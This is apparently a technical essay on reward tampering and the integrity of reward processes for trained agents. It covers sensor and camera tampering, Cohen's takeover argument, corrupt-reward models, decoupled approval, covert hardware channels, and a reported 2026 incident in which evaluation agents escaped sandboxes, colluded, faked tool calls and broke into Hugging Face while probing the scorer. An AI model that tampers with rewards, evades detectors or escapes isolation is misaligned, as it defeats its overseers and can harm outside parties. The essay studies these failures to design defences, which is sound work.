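Once an attempt at tampering succeeds, training is likely to reinforce it. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts under GRPO, seven honest attempts receive a reward of 0 and one that tampers receives 1. The group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.33, so the tampering attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. The update makes tampering more likely, which raises the probability in the table's first column.

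An agent can also search deliberately for an exception that random testing would miss. Suppose a scorer skips its checks whenever the workspace contains a file with a particular eight-letter name. There are 26⁸ such names, about 209 billion, so 300 random pairs have roughly a one in 700 million chance of including it. An agent that finds the name in the scorer's documentation could use it on the first attempt. The 1% bound applies only to pairs drawn the way the tester drew them, so it doesn't cover an agent that is looking for the exception.

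Choosing better pairs of runs to compare helps more than testing more pairs, as Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) showed in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*. They planted six bugs, one at a time, in a tiny simulated computer that tracks secret data, and searched for pairs of runs that violated noninterference. With randomly chosen instructions, they ran about 24,000 tests per second for up to five minutes per bug and missed two of the six. Most of the random programs crashed almost immediately. They then built each program step by step, choosing only instructions that would not crash it. This method ran far fewer tests per second but found every bug, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for the hardest.

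They also found that testing the unwinding conditions, which concern single steps, can be much more effective than testing whole runs. For a reward process, a tester could start from many possible intermediate states, including ones that are hard to reach, and check whether one more action by the agent changes anything the scorer can see.

A tester can also use an agent to look for violations. Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack in a loop that attacks a benchmark, repairs the flaws it finds, and attacks again. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. This kind of search is closer to what a trained agent would do, though a stronger agent may find something the auditor missed. Where possible, it's better to remove an influence by construction, as the secret shuffle does for the hash seed, so that testers don't have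 to sample its values.

### Rewards computed from a signed record

Ghosh's signed environments compute the reward from a protected record, so they can also enforce rules about how an agent works. The agent can run commands only through a program called the harness. Its web requests go to a proxy that returns only prepared answers and forwards nothing, while a packet filter blocks other outside connections. A sensor watches the files the agent must not open. A separate signer, on a network the agent can't reach, signs each command and web request before it takes effect, and each forbidden file access when the sensor reports it.

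When the episode ends, a verifier with no network connection checks the signatures and calculates the reward from the record and the final state. A missing or altered record scores 0. Anyone with the record can repeat the calculation.

The verifier evaluates actions by their effects rather than by the wording of commands. This distinction was important in the leaked-credential task, where agents broke the rule by searching the whole repository without naming the forbidden file. Some agents filtered that file out of the results, perhaps to stay within the rules, but the sensor had already recorded that the search opened it.

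Violations occurred in 11 of the 24 episodes: 7 of 8 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3 of 8 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1 of 8 for Opus 5.5. The paragraph that brought this to zero in the control version restated the rule, named the files the agent could search, and said that filtering the output would not excuse opening the others. Ghosh therefore can't tell whether the reminder or the clarification prevented the violations. With only 24 episodes, the 95% interval for the control's violation rate still extends to 14%.

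Before releasing a task, Ghosh requires its grader to pass a "release gate", which checks that honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. The three released tasks have 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats in total. Most of the cheats complete the task correctly but add one violation, so only the violation can explain the zero. This is a good check for any grader, but it covers only the cheats that someone has thought of. During development, one script stored the new credential backwards in a file where it wasn't allowed and still scored 1. Ghosh fixed the grader and added the trick to the list of cheats.

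Ghosh also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took no rewarded shortcut in 127 episodes on eight tasks. If the episodes were independent, the calculation used for the 300 pairs puts the rate of such shortcuts below about 2.3%. Only one of the eight tasks is public. No model had trained against the graders, and an agent would have the most opportunity to find a flaw in them during such training.

A signature shows that nobody changed an entry after the signer accepted it, but not that the entry was true or that the record is complete. Accuracy and completeness depend on the harness, the proxy, the packet filter, the sensor, the audit logs of the task's services, and the operating system underneath. The sensor is more exposed than the signer because it runs inside the agent's container. The agent lacks administrator rights there, but could interfere with the sensor if it gained them.

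The packet filter also allows connections within the agent's own container. One agent reached its container's control service from inside, and on a similar platform the filter alone would not have stopped that request. The harness would have recorded the command, but the grader would have needed a rule to recognise what the command did.

Ghosh lists other gaps. The sensor would not detect a copy of a secret made before the episode began, and the proxy would not detect a secret the agent encrypted before sending it. The verifier checks only certain lines of the agent's final report.

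Ghosh works at Cygnux Labs, which offers eighteen further tasks to companies under a commercial licence, and so has a financial interest in the method's success. The code, the three released tasks and the scores of 76 episodes are public, so others can repeat that part of the evaluation. To check the results on the unreleased tasks, they would have to ask the company for access.

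## Rewards that depend on sensors and people

Hidden tests can stay on a machine that a coding agent never touches, because their contents don't depend on what the agent does. A reward for cleaning a room needs a measurement of the room as its privileged input, and that measurement has to depend on what the agent does, because the agent's job is to change the room.

### Why integrity fails by design

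The argument has three premises:

1. The reward is about the state of the world, and the reward code learns about that state only through measurements.
2. Doing the task changes that state.
3. The measurements depend on that state.

The measurement therefore differs depending on whether the agent does the task or does nothing. Property A requires every privileged input to be the same whatever the agent does, so the property fails even if the agent is honest and the equipment has no bugs. A measurement that satisfied Property A would give the same reading for a clean room and a dirty one, so the agent could learn nothing from it.

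This shows only that the agent can influence the reading. To falsify it, the agent must be able to change something that affects the reading but that the designer doesn't care about. This is possible with most physical sensors, and with people. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise. The researchers expect feedback that agents can influence to become normal in important uses of reinforcement learning, especially where people provide the feedback.

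### A cleaning robot and its camera

Suppose a floor starts with ten dirty patches. A ceiling camera counts the dirty patches in its view, and the reward is 1 minus a tenth of that count.

| What the robot does | Dirty patches on the floor | Patches the camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Vacuums six patches | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Slides a rug over six patches | 10 | 4 | 0.6 |
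| Covers the lens | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Vacuuming, moving the rug and covering the lens all change the reading, so Property A forbids all three. Taint analysis can't distinguish them, since it would mark the camera image as agent-influenced in every case. A rule against touching the camera would stop the robot from covering the lens but not from moving the rug. It would also stop the robot from wiping dust off the lens, even though that makes the reading more accurate.

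If the designer declared the camera image to be the submission, Property B would hold because the reward depends only on the image, but a black image would count as legitimate work. It is better to declare the true state of the floor to be the submission. Doing nothing, moving the rug and covering the lens then violate Property B, because they earn rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 but all leave the same ten dirty patches. Vacuuming changes the floor, so Property B allows it to earn a different reward.

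But applying that test requires knowing how many dirty patches there really are, which the camera was meant to measure. An information-flow rule can separate vacuuming from the other two only with a model of what the reading means, such as which floors should produce which images under what conditions.

The conditions that feedback needs can be hard to list. Kumar and colleagues point out that an assistant might enlarge the text on a user's screen for good reasons but make part of a feedback survey harder to notice. They say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve those conditions.

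### What the exceptions cost

Some rewards concern only a simulation, such as the result of a simulated game, which a program can read directly from the simulator. Kumar and colleagues count many current uses of reinforcement learning as secure because the agent's actions are clearly separated from the feedback. But a simulated reward covers only what the simulator represents, so a robot that cleans a simulated room perfectly may do badly with a kind of dirt that nobody simulated.

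A one-way sensor sends readings out and accepts no commands. This protects the camera's settings and its connection to the reward code, but light still has to enter the lens, so the robot can fool the camera with the rug or the cover as before. Shielding the camera from everything the robot can affect would also block its view of the floor.

Sealed rooms restrict what the agent can reach. Robotics laboratories often keep a robot physically apart from the computers that calculate its reward, which protects the reward code and the stored score but not the camera's view. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen goes further and proposes sealing the human operator in with the AI for each episode, and ending the episode if anything threatens the seal. The agent could still try to persuade the operator. Cohen admits that this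 would be an ordeal to set up and doesn't expect many developers to do it unless regulation requires them to.

People can also give ratings after the fact. If an inspector arrives once the robot is off, the robot can't react to the inspector. But the inspector still sees the room as the robot left it, and has to lift the rug to find any dirt hidden there. Thorough checks can also be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and finds subtle changes to the profit calculation that inflate the result. Selling all the assets would reveal the problem, for instance if holdings valued at $1 million sold for only $10, but doing this regularly would cost the firm a lot of money.

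Finally, a designer can train the agent entirely on data that people collected and rated before it acted. The agent then has little or no opportunity to affect the ratings, but it can't learn from its own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues expect real systems to cycle through collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the agent influence the next round of ratings.

### The message and what it refers to

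Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that even a very intelligent agent may not conclude that the reward stands for a clean floor and pursue that. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may infer that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which it is the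 number in the camera's image. The two models predict the same reward until something comes between the box and the camera.

| Situation | Number on the box | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper reading "1" in front of the lens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can hold up the paper as an experiment. The result refutes the distal model, which the designer wanted the agent to learn. An agent that maximises reward under the proximal model will try to control what the camera sees.

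The designer could press a button during such episodes to tell the agent that the reward doesn't count. But the proximal model can account for this if it changes to "the number the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button". Cohen thinks it may be worth studying whether many such corrections could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

The full argument has six assumptions, and Cohen describes ways for most of them to fail.

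| Assumption about an advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do | The task is narrow enough to do well without working out where reward comes from |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | The designer makes it pessimistic about the unknown |
| It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model | It has only ever seen chessboards, so "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model with a computer in it |
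| It can test the two models cheaply | It cares only about the near future, so an experiment uses up much of the time that matters to it, or it has stopped learning |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, given enough possible actions | The sealed room provides such an argument |
| It can probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Cohen considers failure unlikely |

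The first four assumptions lead the agent to adopt the proximal model. Cohen argues that with the other two, the agent would take control of whatever people could use to interfere with its reward. When the interviewer suggests tamper-proof wiring, Cohen replies that the argument already allows for tampering to be very hard and is about agents capable of taking over the world.

Some critics object that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. An agent could learn to care about winning games and not about the reward signal. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early what produces reward in each game and then pursue that. It could apply the same strategy elsewhere.

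This is a good argument that a capable agent must be able to investigate where its reward comes from. It's a weaker argument that the agent will act on the proximal model, because ordinary training rewards both models equally wherever they agree. That conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third assumption. Cohen defends the assumption by saying that an agent working in the real world will need detailed models of cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

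A simple agent can also end up covering the lens without forming any hypothesis about its reward. It only has to try the action once and receive a higher score.

### Learning from rewards that may be corrupt

Other researchers start from the assumption that feedback is corruptible and ask what an agent can still learn. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards. In a corrupt reward MDP, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only

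R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1.

They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the true rewards from the start. Under their impossibility result, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret that any agent could have. The robot might suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward could equally be the corrupt one.

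Milder conditions don't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises observed reward can still lose an average of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states, even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach and stay in any state, and many states have high true rewards. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly, because it sees the reward for a state only while it is in that state, so observations from other states can't contradict a corrupt reading.

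With richer data, an agent can rule out false rewards by contradiction. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the agent can observe the rewards of both states from either one. From each state it sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If either reward were false, both states would have to be corrupt, which contradicts the assumption, so the agent can be sure that both rewards are true. An ordinary learner sees only the reward of the state it is in, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Since either state could be corrupt, it can't rule out that both true rewards are 0, or that both are 1.

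More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. With q = 2, five states are enough, since at least three are uncorrupted. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

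The designer still has to guarantee that some viewpoints are safe, or that corruption stays below the limit, which amounts to assuming integrity for part of the measurement system. Five cameras would be enough against a robot that can cover only two lenses, but none of them could see what the robot hides under the rug.

Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among states whose observed reward passes a threshold, a method called quantilisation. They tested it on a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt. A standard Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of only 0.009, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents observed about the same reward and earned an average true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. The method relies on good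 states far outnumbering corrupt ones, which may not be the case for an agent that can create new ways to tamper.

### Feedback made of movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues generalised this model in 2020 to cover other forms of feedback, such as demonstrations and approval. In their corrupt feedback MDP, the agent takes an action and sends a query, such as how good some other action would be. The feedback provider answers correctly, but the answer passes through a corruption function that depends on the state the agent's action produced. The agent never sees the true reward, which is used only to judge its performance.

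REALab is a three-dimensional simulation for testing agents when no protected channel carries their reward. The agent walks around collecting apples. The feedback provider sets each reward as the distance between two blocks in the same space, and the agent reads the reward from that distance. Pushing one block distorts the current reading, while pushing the other distorts all later ones.

The simulator keeps the number that the provider wrote, so researchers can measure tampering as the difference between that number and the one the agent reads. A real camera has no such record of the correct reading. In REALab, an agent can also avoid tampering by collecting apples without ever noticing the blocks. When the blocks were too far away, agents never discovered that they could tamper, and the researchers had to move the blocks closer. The tampering rates are therefore little evidence of how often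 agents would tamper elsewhere, though they are still useful for comparing agents in the same set-up.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a way of learning from feedback that the agent can corrupt. A supervisor gives each proposed action an approval score that already takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to maximise only the next score. Each step then works as follows:

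1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor to rate the other.
3. The rating arrives, possibly corrupted by the action the agent carried out.
4. Training makes the rated action more or less likely according to its score. It doesn't use the score to reinforce the action the agent carried out.

Suppose a robot can either vacuum, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. A single parameter θ sets the probability of vacuuming, which is currently 1/2. Ignoring the learning rate, a score of d changes θ by +d/2 if the rated action is vacuuming and by −d/2 if it is pressing.

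An ordinary learner gets a rating for the action it took. Vacuuming scores 1 and raises θ by 0.5, while pressing scores 10 and lowers θ by 5. On average θ falls by 2.25, so the robot learns to press the button.

With decoupled approval there are four equally likely cases.

| Action taken | Action rated | Score received | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Vacuum | 1 | +0.5 |
| Vacuum | Press | 0 | 0 |
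| Press | Vacuum | 11 | +5.5 |
| Press | Press | 10 | −5 |

The average change is now +0.25, the same as if the button did nothing. Pressing the button inflates the score for vacuuming as often as the score for pressing, so the extra 10 points add 5 in one case and subtract 5 in the other.

The same cancellation works for any policy. Let k be the rated action, δ(k) its true approval and c the corruption. The expected update is

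E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The corruption separates from the rest because the agent draws its two actions independently. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so changes in them cancel out. The corruption therefore disappears on average, but a single update can still be large and point the wrong way, as the change of −5 does after a press.

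The proof covers additive, query-independent corruption, which adds the same amount to the score whichever action the supervisor is rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action improves only its own ratings, for example if the robot persuades the supervisor that pressing buttons is good. If the extra 10 points apply only to ratings of pressing, the third row of the table becomes +0.5 and the average change becomes −1.

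In this example, if x is the current probability of pressing, the average change is

x(1 − x)(1 − 10x)

This is positive as long as x is below 10%, so decoupled approval would still discourage pressing if pressing started out rare. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something similar holds more generally, but they haven't proved it.

In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The table gives results for the versions of approval that used policy gradients, a training method like the one in the example.

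| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reads its reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling, because an agent that maximises only its next approval score gains nothing by crossing the room to reach the blocks. It tampered only when collecting apples brought it close to them. Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that could gain nothing from moving the blocks. With Q-learning, tampering fell from 26% to 12%.

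Penalizing detected tampering can teach an agent to evade the detector. On a standard agent that hadn't trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. The agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

These results are from one simulated task with two training runs for most agents. The approval scores were unrealistically good because they came from a neural network that had trained with secure access to the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, without seeing their results. In the essay, Cohen objects that people can't reliably value an advanced agent's most creative plans, so an agent that learns from such judgements would act much like one that imitates people. Like the other incentive methods, decoupled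 approval doesn't restore Property A.

Later work has developed the short-sighted part of the method. *MONA* (2025) trains agents to maximise only the reward for their next step, to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. That reward reflects an overseer's judgement of where the step will lead. The judgement must not depend on the actual outcome, since that would reintroduce the incentive to manipulate it. There seems to be no published test of decoupled approval itself on current language-model agents. Such agents could make the single-step approach harder to apply, because one high-level instruction can start a long series of actions. An overseer who approves "tidy the room" may not foresee that the robot will move the rug.

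## Physical channels that the formal model leaves out

The computers that run and score a coding agent's work are physical objects, even though its reward needs no camera or human rater. They give off heat, draw power and take time, and they can affect one another in ways that file permissions and type rules don't cover. A noninterference proof covers only the inputs, outputs and states in its model, so it doesn't rule out these interactions.

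Suppose an agent has to make a program faster, and its reward is the old program's running time divided by the new one's. Both programs take 10 seconds at the processor's normal speed, so an honest run earns 1. Now suppose the agent keeps the processor busy until just before the scorer times the old program. The hot chip runs at 80% of its normal speed, so the old program takes 12.5 seconds. The chip then cools, the new program takes 10 seconds, and the agent earns 1.25 for no improvement. Every file, test and line of reward code is the same as in the honest run. The measured time is a privileged input, so the real system violates Property A, but a model without temperature would satisfy it.

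The gap can be stated exactly. Let s be the machine's state in the model, and let h be everything physical that the model omits, such as temperatures and voltages. The proof assumes that action a leads to the state step(s, a). On the real machine the next state may also depend on h, so call it real(s, h, a). The theorem carries over if

real(s, h, a) = step(s, a) for every s, a and h that can occur

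and if the outputs match in the same way. The proof cannot establish this equation, because h isn't in the model. Engineers have to support it with measurements and knowledge of the hardware.

### Assumptions that a physical agent can break

| Assumption | How an agent could break it |
|---|---|
| The list of channels is complete | It uses a shared service, cable or room that the designer did not think of as a connection |
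| Hardware behaves as specified | A robot overheats the scoring computer or disturbs its power supply, and the computer makes errors |
| Time and power are not outputs | It keeps a shared processor busy, so the scorer measures a longer running time |
| The agent is separate from the machine that scores it | Its own circuitry becomes part of the measuring equipment |

Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson wanted to stop a program from passing on its user's data, and saw that the program could leak data even through the size of its bill. Lampson proposed listing every channel and blocking each one, but doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a moderately complex system.

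Fixing bugs doesn't eliminate physical channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Hardware that works properly can also create a channel, for example when a processor slows down because it is hot.

Checking channels one at a time can miss an agent's influence. Suppose a scorer takes two readings. The first is a fair coin toss. The second repeats the first if the agent does nothing and reverses it if the agent acts. Each reading on its own is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, so separate tests find no influence. But if the scorer gives a reward only when the readings match, the agent's choice completely determines the reward.

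### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best example of proof applied to real software is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs when. Computer-checked proofs show that, in supported configurations, seL4 prevents programs from modifying data without authorisation (integrity), interfering with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learning other programs' information without authorisation (confidentiality). The Australian research centre NICTA (2013) presented the information-flow theorem, which establishes a form of intransitive noninterference, the kind of policy Rushby studied, for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code.

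These names can mislead a reward designer. seL4's integrity theorem doesn't rule out an agent slowing down the reward code, because this influences the code without modifying any data. Noninterference from the agent to the reward code would prevent such influence. In seL4's terms, this is confidentiality, with the agent as the party whose activity must stay hidden and the reward code as the observer.

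Unfortunately, the confidentiality theorem is also the one that depends on a complete list of channels. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, and the project says outright that this is false. The conclusion therefore holds only for channels in the model, which do not include timing. All the proofs also assume that:

- the hardware works as modelled, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions;
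- a few hundred lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct;
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.

These are reasonable assumptions about a server in a locked room. They are much less reasonable if a robot can reach the server's cables.

The seL4 project's record suggests that the remaining risk lies in the proofs' assumptions. The project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code, or an integrity defect since integrity was proved. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs assume to be correct, including start-up code and code that relies on assumptions about hardware.

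When one program uses memory, it changes what the processor's cache holds, which can make another program's data faster or slower to reach. Mechanisms called time protection address this timing channel by dividing the caches that can be divided, clearing the rest, and making every switch between programs take a fixed time. In July 2026, Sison reported in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that researchers had built and tested these mechanisms on several processor types, but that the proof for the kernel's abstract model was still in progress. A proof for the C code must also show that the code touches only the memory the abstract model allows. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) covers this requirement.

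Memory that the agent can read but not change can still carry information from the agent back to the reward code. Suppose the reward code writes a task description into such memory. When the agent reads it, the cache changes, and the reward code may later run measurably faster or slower. Sison explains that copying the data into separate memory is slow and that reserving part of the cache for it wastes space, so the team has turned to a processor whose cache can be cleared in parts.

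Sison also argues that the existing proofs are not yet strong enough to verify programs that run on seL4, because those programs rely on kernel behaviour that nobody has proved in the necessary form. So a type-checked reward program running on seL4 would still not be a fully proved reward process.

### The circuit that became a radio

An optimiser can use a physical channel without understanding it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. A computer generated arrangements of ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, measured each real circuit's output, and bred new arrangements from the best. Because oscillation rarely arises by chance, the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

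Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and the metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

The scoring program was intact, so this was reward gaming rather than tampering. The weak criterion rewarded the gaming, but the gaming also depended on a route from the room into the circuit that the experimenters had not considered. If an agent had such a route, it could break secrecy, because signals from other machines would reach the agent being tested.

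Earlier circuits came closer to breaking the separation between agent and scorer. They worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had filtered its power supply.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the simulation's author decides in advance how a circuit and its surroundings can interact. A formal model of a reward process has the same limit. But Bird and Layzell's search directly controlled electrical components, while a language-model agent affects hardware mostly through the software it runs. The experiment shows that blind search can find unmodelled routes, but not how often software agents would find them.

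### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, isolation failed on a large scale through ordinary software. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but they could install software packages through an internal service that many sandboxes shared. Between July 11 and 13, some of the agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

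The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wrote the second.

| Isolation assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot communicate with each other | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared package service |
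| Agents cannot reach the internet | Agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability in the same service |
| An agent stays inside its sandbox | Two agents separately gained top-level access to the virtual machine around theirs |
| The record shows what an agent did | At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, all apparently small tests |

The first failure required no bug, because the package service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. The permissions agents needed to install software also let them leave messages there. The second failure also began with a permitted connection. The network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet but had to let it use the package service.

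OpenAI had made a repair just before the incident, but the list of channels was still incomplete. Agents had compromised the same service in late June. OpenAI took the affected installation offline on July 5, blocked the weak points it knew about, and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. From July 8, agents exploited a different vulnerability. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

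The two investigations' findings about the records seem to conflict. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. A reward computed from transcripts would need that separate record.

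Accounts also differ on the agents' goal. On July 21, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* also described the goal as hidden answers, and OpenAI's technical report still says the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked.

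Their explanation fits the details better. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the targets. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool or alter the scoring, and hoped that other test runs stored at Hugging Face would show how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared, and submitting the flags would have worked.

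So secrecy had already failed before the break-in, and the agents were now looking for ways to break integrity. Some agents may still have wanted solutions, since some of the earliest requests on the message board were for public material about the tests. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that this analysis probably contains mistakes they did not catch.

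The incident also breaks the assumption in Properties A and B that everything outside one agent is fixed. If agents can communicate, the designer has to treat the whole group as the untrusted party. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others about the scorer. The argument that an agent won't tamper if it gains nothing for itself would not have applied to them.

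### Bounding influence instead of excluding it

If nobody can show that every channel is closed, a designer might try to show that the agent's total influence is small. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* measures such influence in bits. It defines "contamination" as the amount of information that trusted inputs and outputs reveal about untrusted inputs. The paper suggests that a little contamination might be acceptable, for example in a program that combines readings from trusted and untrusted sensors, if the untrusted ones can't distort the result much.

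Average contamination depends on how often the agent takes each action, which makes it a poor guide during training. Suppose an agent can use a hidden route that always raises its reward from 0 to 1.

| How often the agent uses the route | Information passing through it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| In 0.1% of episodes | 0.011 bit | 0.001 |
| In half of episodes | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| In every episode | 0 bits | 1 |

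The leak looks negligible in the first row. In the last row, tampering determines the entire reward, but the measured leak is zero because an agent that always does the same thing conveys no information.

A channel's capacity avoids this problem because it is the most information the channel could carry under any pattern of use. Here it is 1 bit in every row. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) describes capacity as a thought experiment in which one can change the probabilities of the inputs. Training actually shifts these probabilities towards whatever earns more reward. A bound on average behaviour before training therefore gives little protection, and the designer needs a bound that holds for every policy.

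Suppose the channel from the agent's policy to the privileged inputs has a capacity of 0.01 bit over one episode. Let P_π be the probability distribution of those inputs under policy π. The bound on reward follows in four steps. The first two use standard results from *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012).

1. Capacity equals the largest divergence from the best common reference. There is therefore one distribution Q such that D(P_π‖Q) ≤ 0.01 bit for every policy π. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P_π/Q) under P_π. In natural units the limit is 0.01 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0069.
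2. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event: TV(P_π, Q) ≤ √(D/2) ≈ √0.0035 ≈ 0.059.
3. Two policies can each differ from Q by 0.059 in opposite directions, so they can differ from each other by up to about 0.118.
4. If both policies submit the same work and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their expected rewards also differ by at most 0.118.

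The bound is nearly exact. Suppose a scorer randomly picks either a lenient test, which the submission passes, or a strict one, which it fails. If the agent can set the probability of the lenient test to either 44.1% or 55.9%, the capacity is about 0.01 bit and the expected reward changes by 0.118.

In the coding example, passing one more of the ten hidden tests adds 0.1 to the reward, so a channel of 0.01 bit could raise the reward by more than an honest improvement would. The square root in step 2 also makes the bound hard to tighten. To keep the difference below 0.01, the designer would have to reduce the capacity to about 0.00007 bit.

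### How small shifts add up

Van Erven and Harremoës show that divergences add over independent steps. If the agent can use the same channel at each step, the bound on how much the distribution of the whole sequence of privileged inputs can differ between two policies grows with the square root of the number of steps.

| Steps, at 0.01 bit each | Largest difference between two policies |
|---|---|
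| 1 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.372 |
| 50 | 0.833 |
| 73 or more | 1, so the bound excludes nothing |

The weakness extends beyond the formula. If the scorer chooses between the lenient and strict tests 101 times and then uses whichever it chose more often, the agent can raise the probability of the lenient test from about 12% to about 88%. If each step instead gives its own reward, the agent can gain up to 0.118 per step, or 11.8 over 100 steps.

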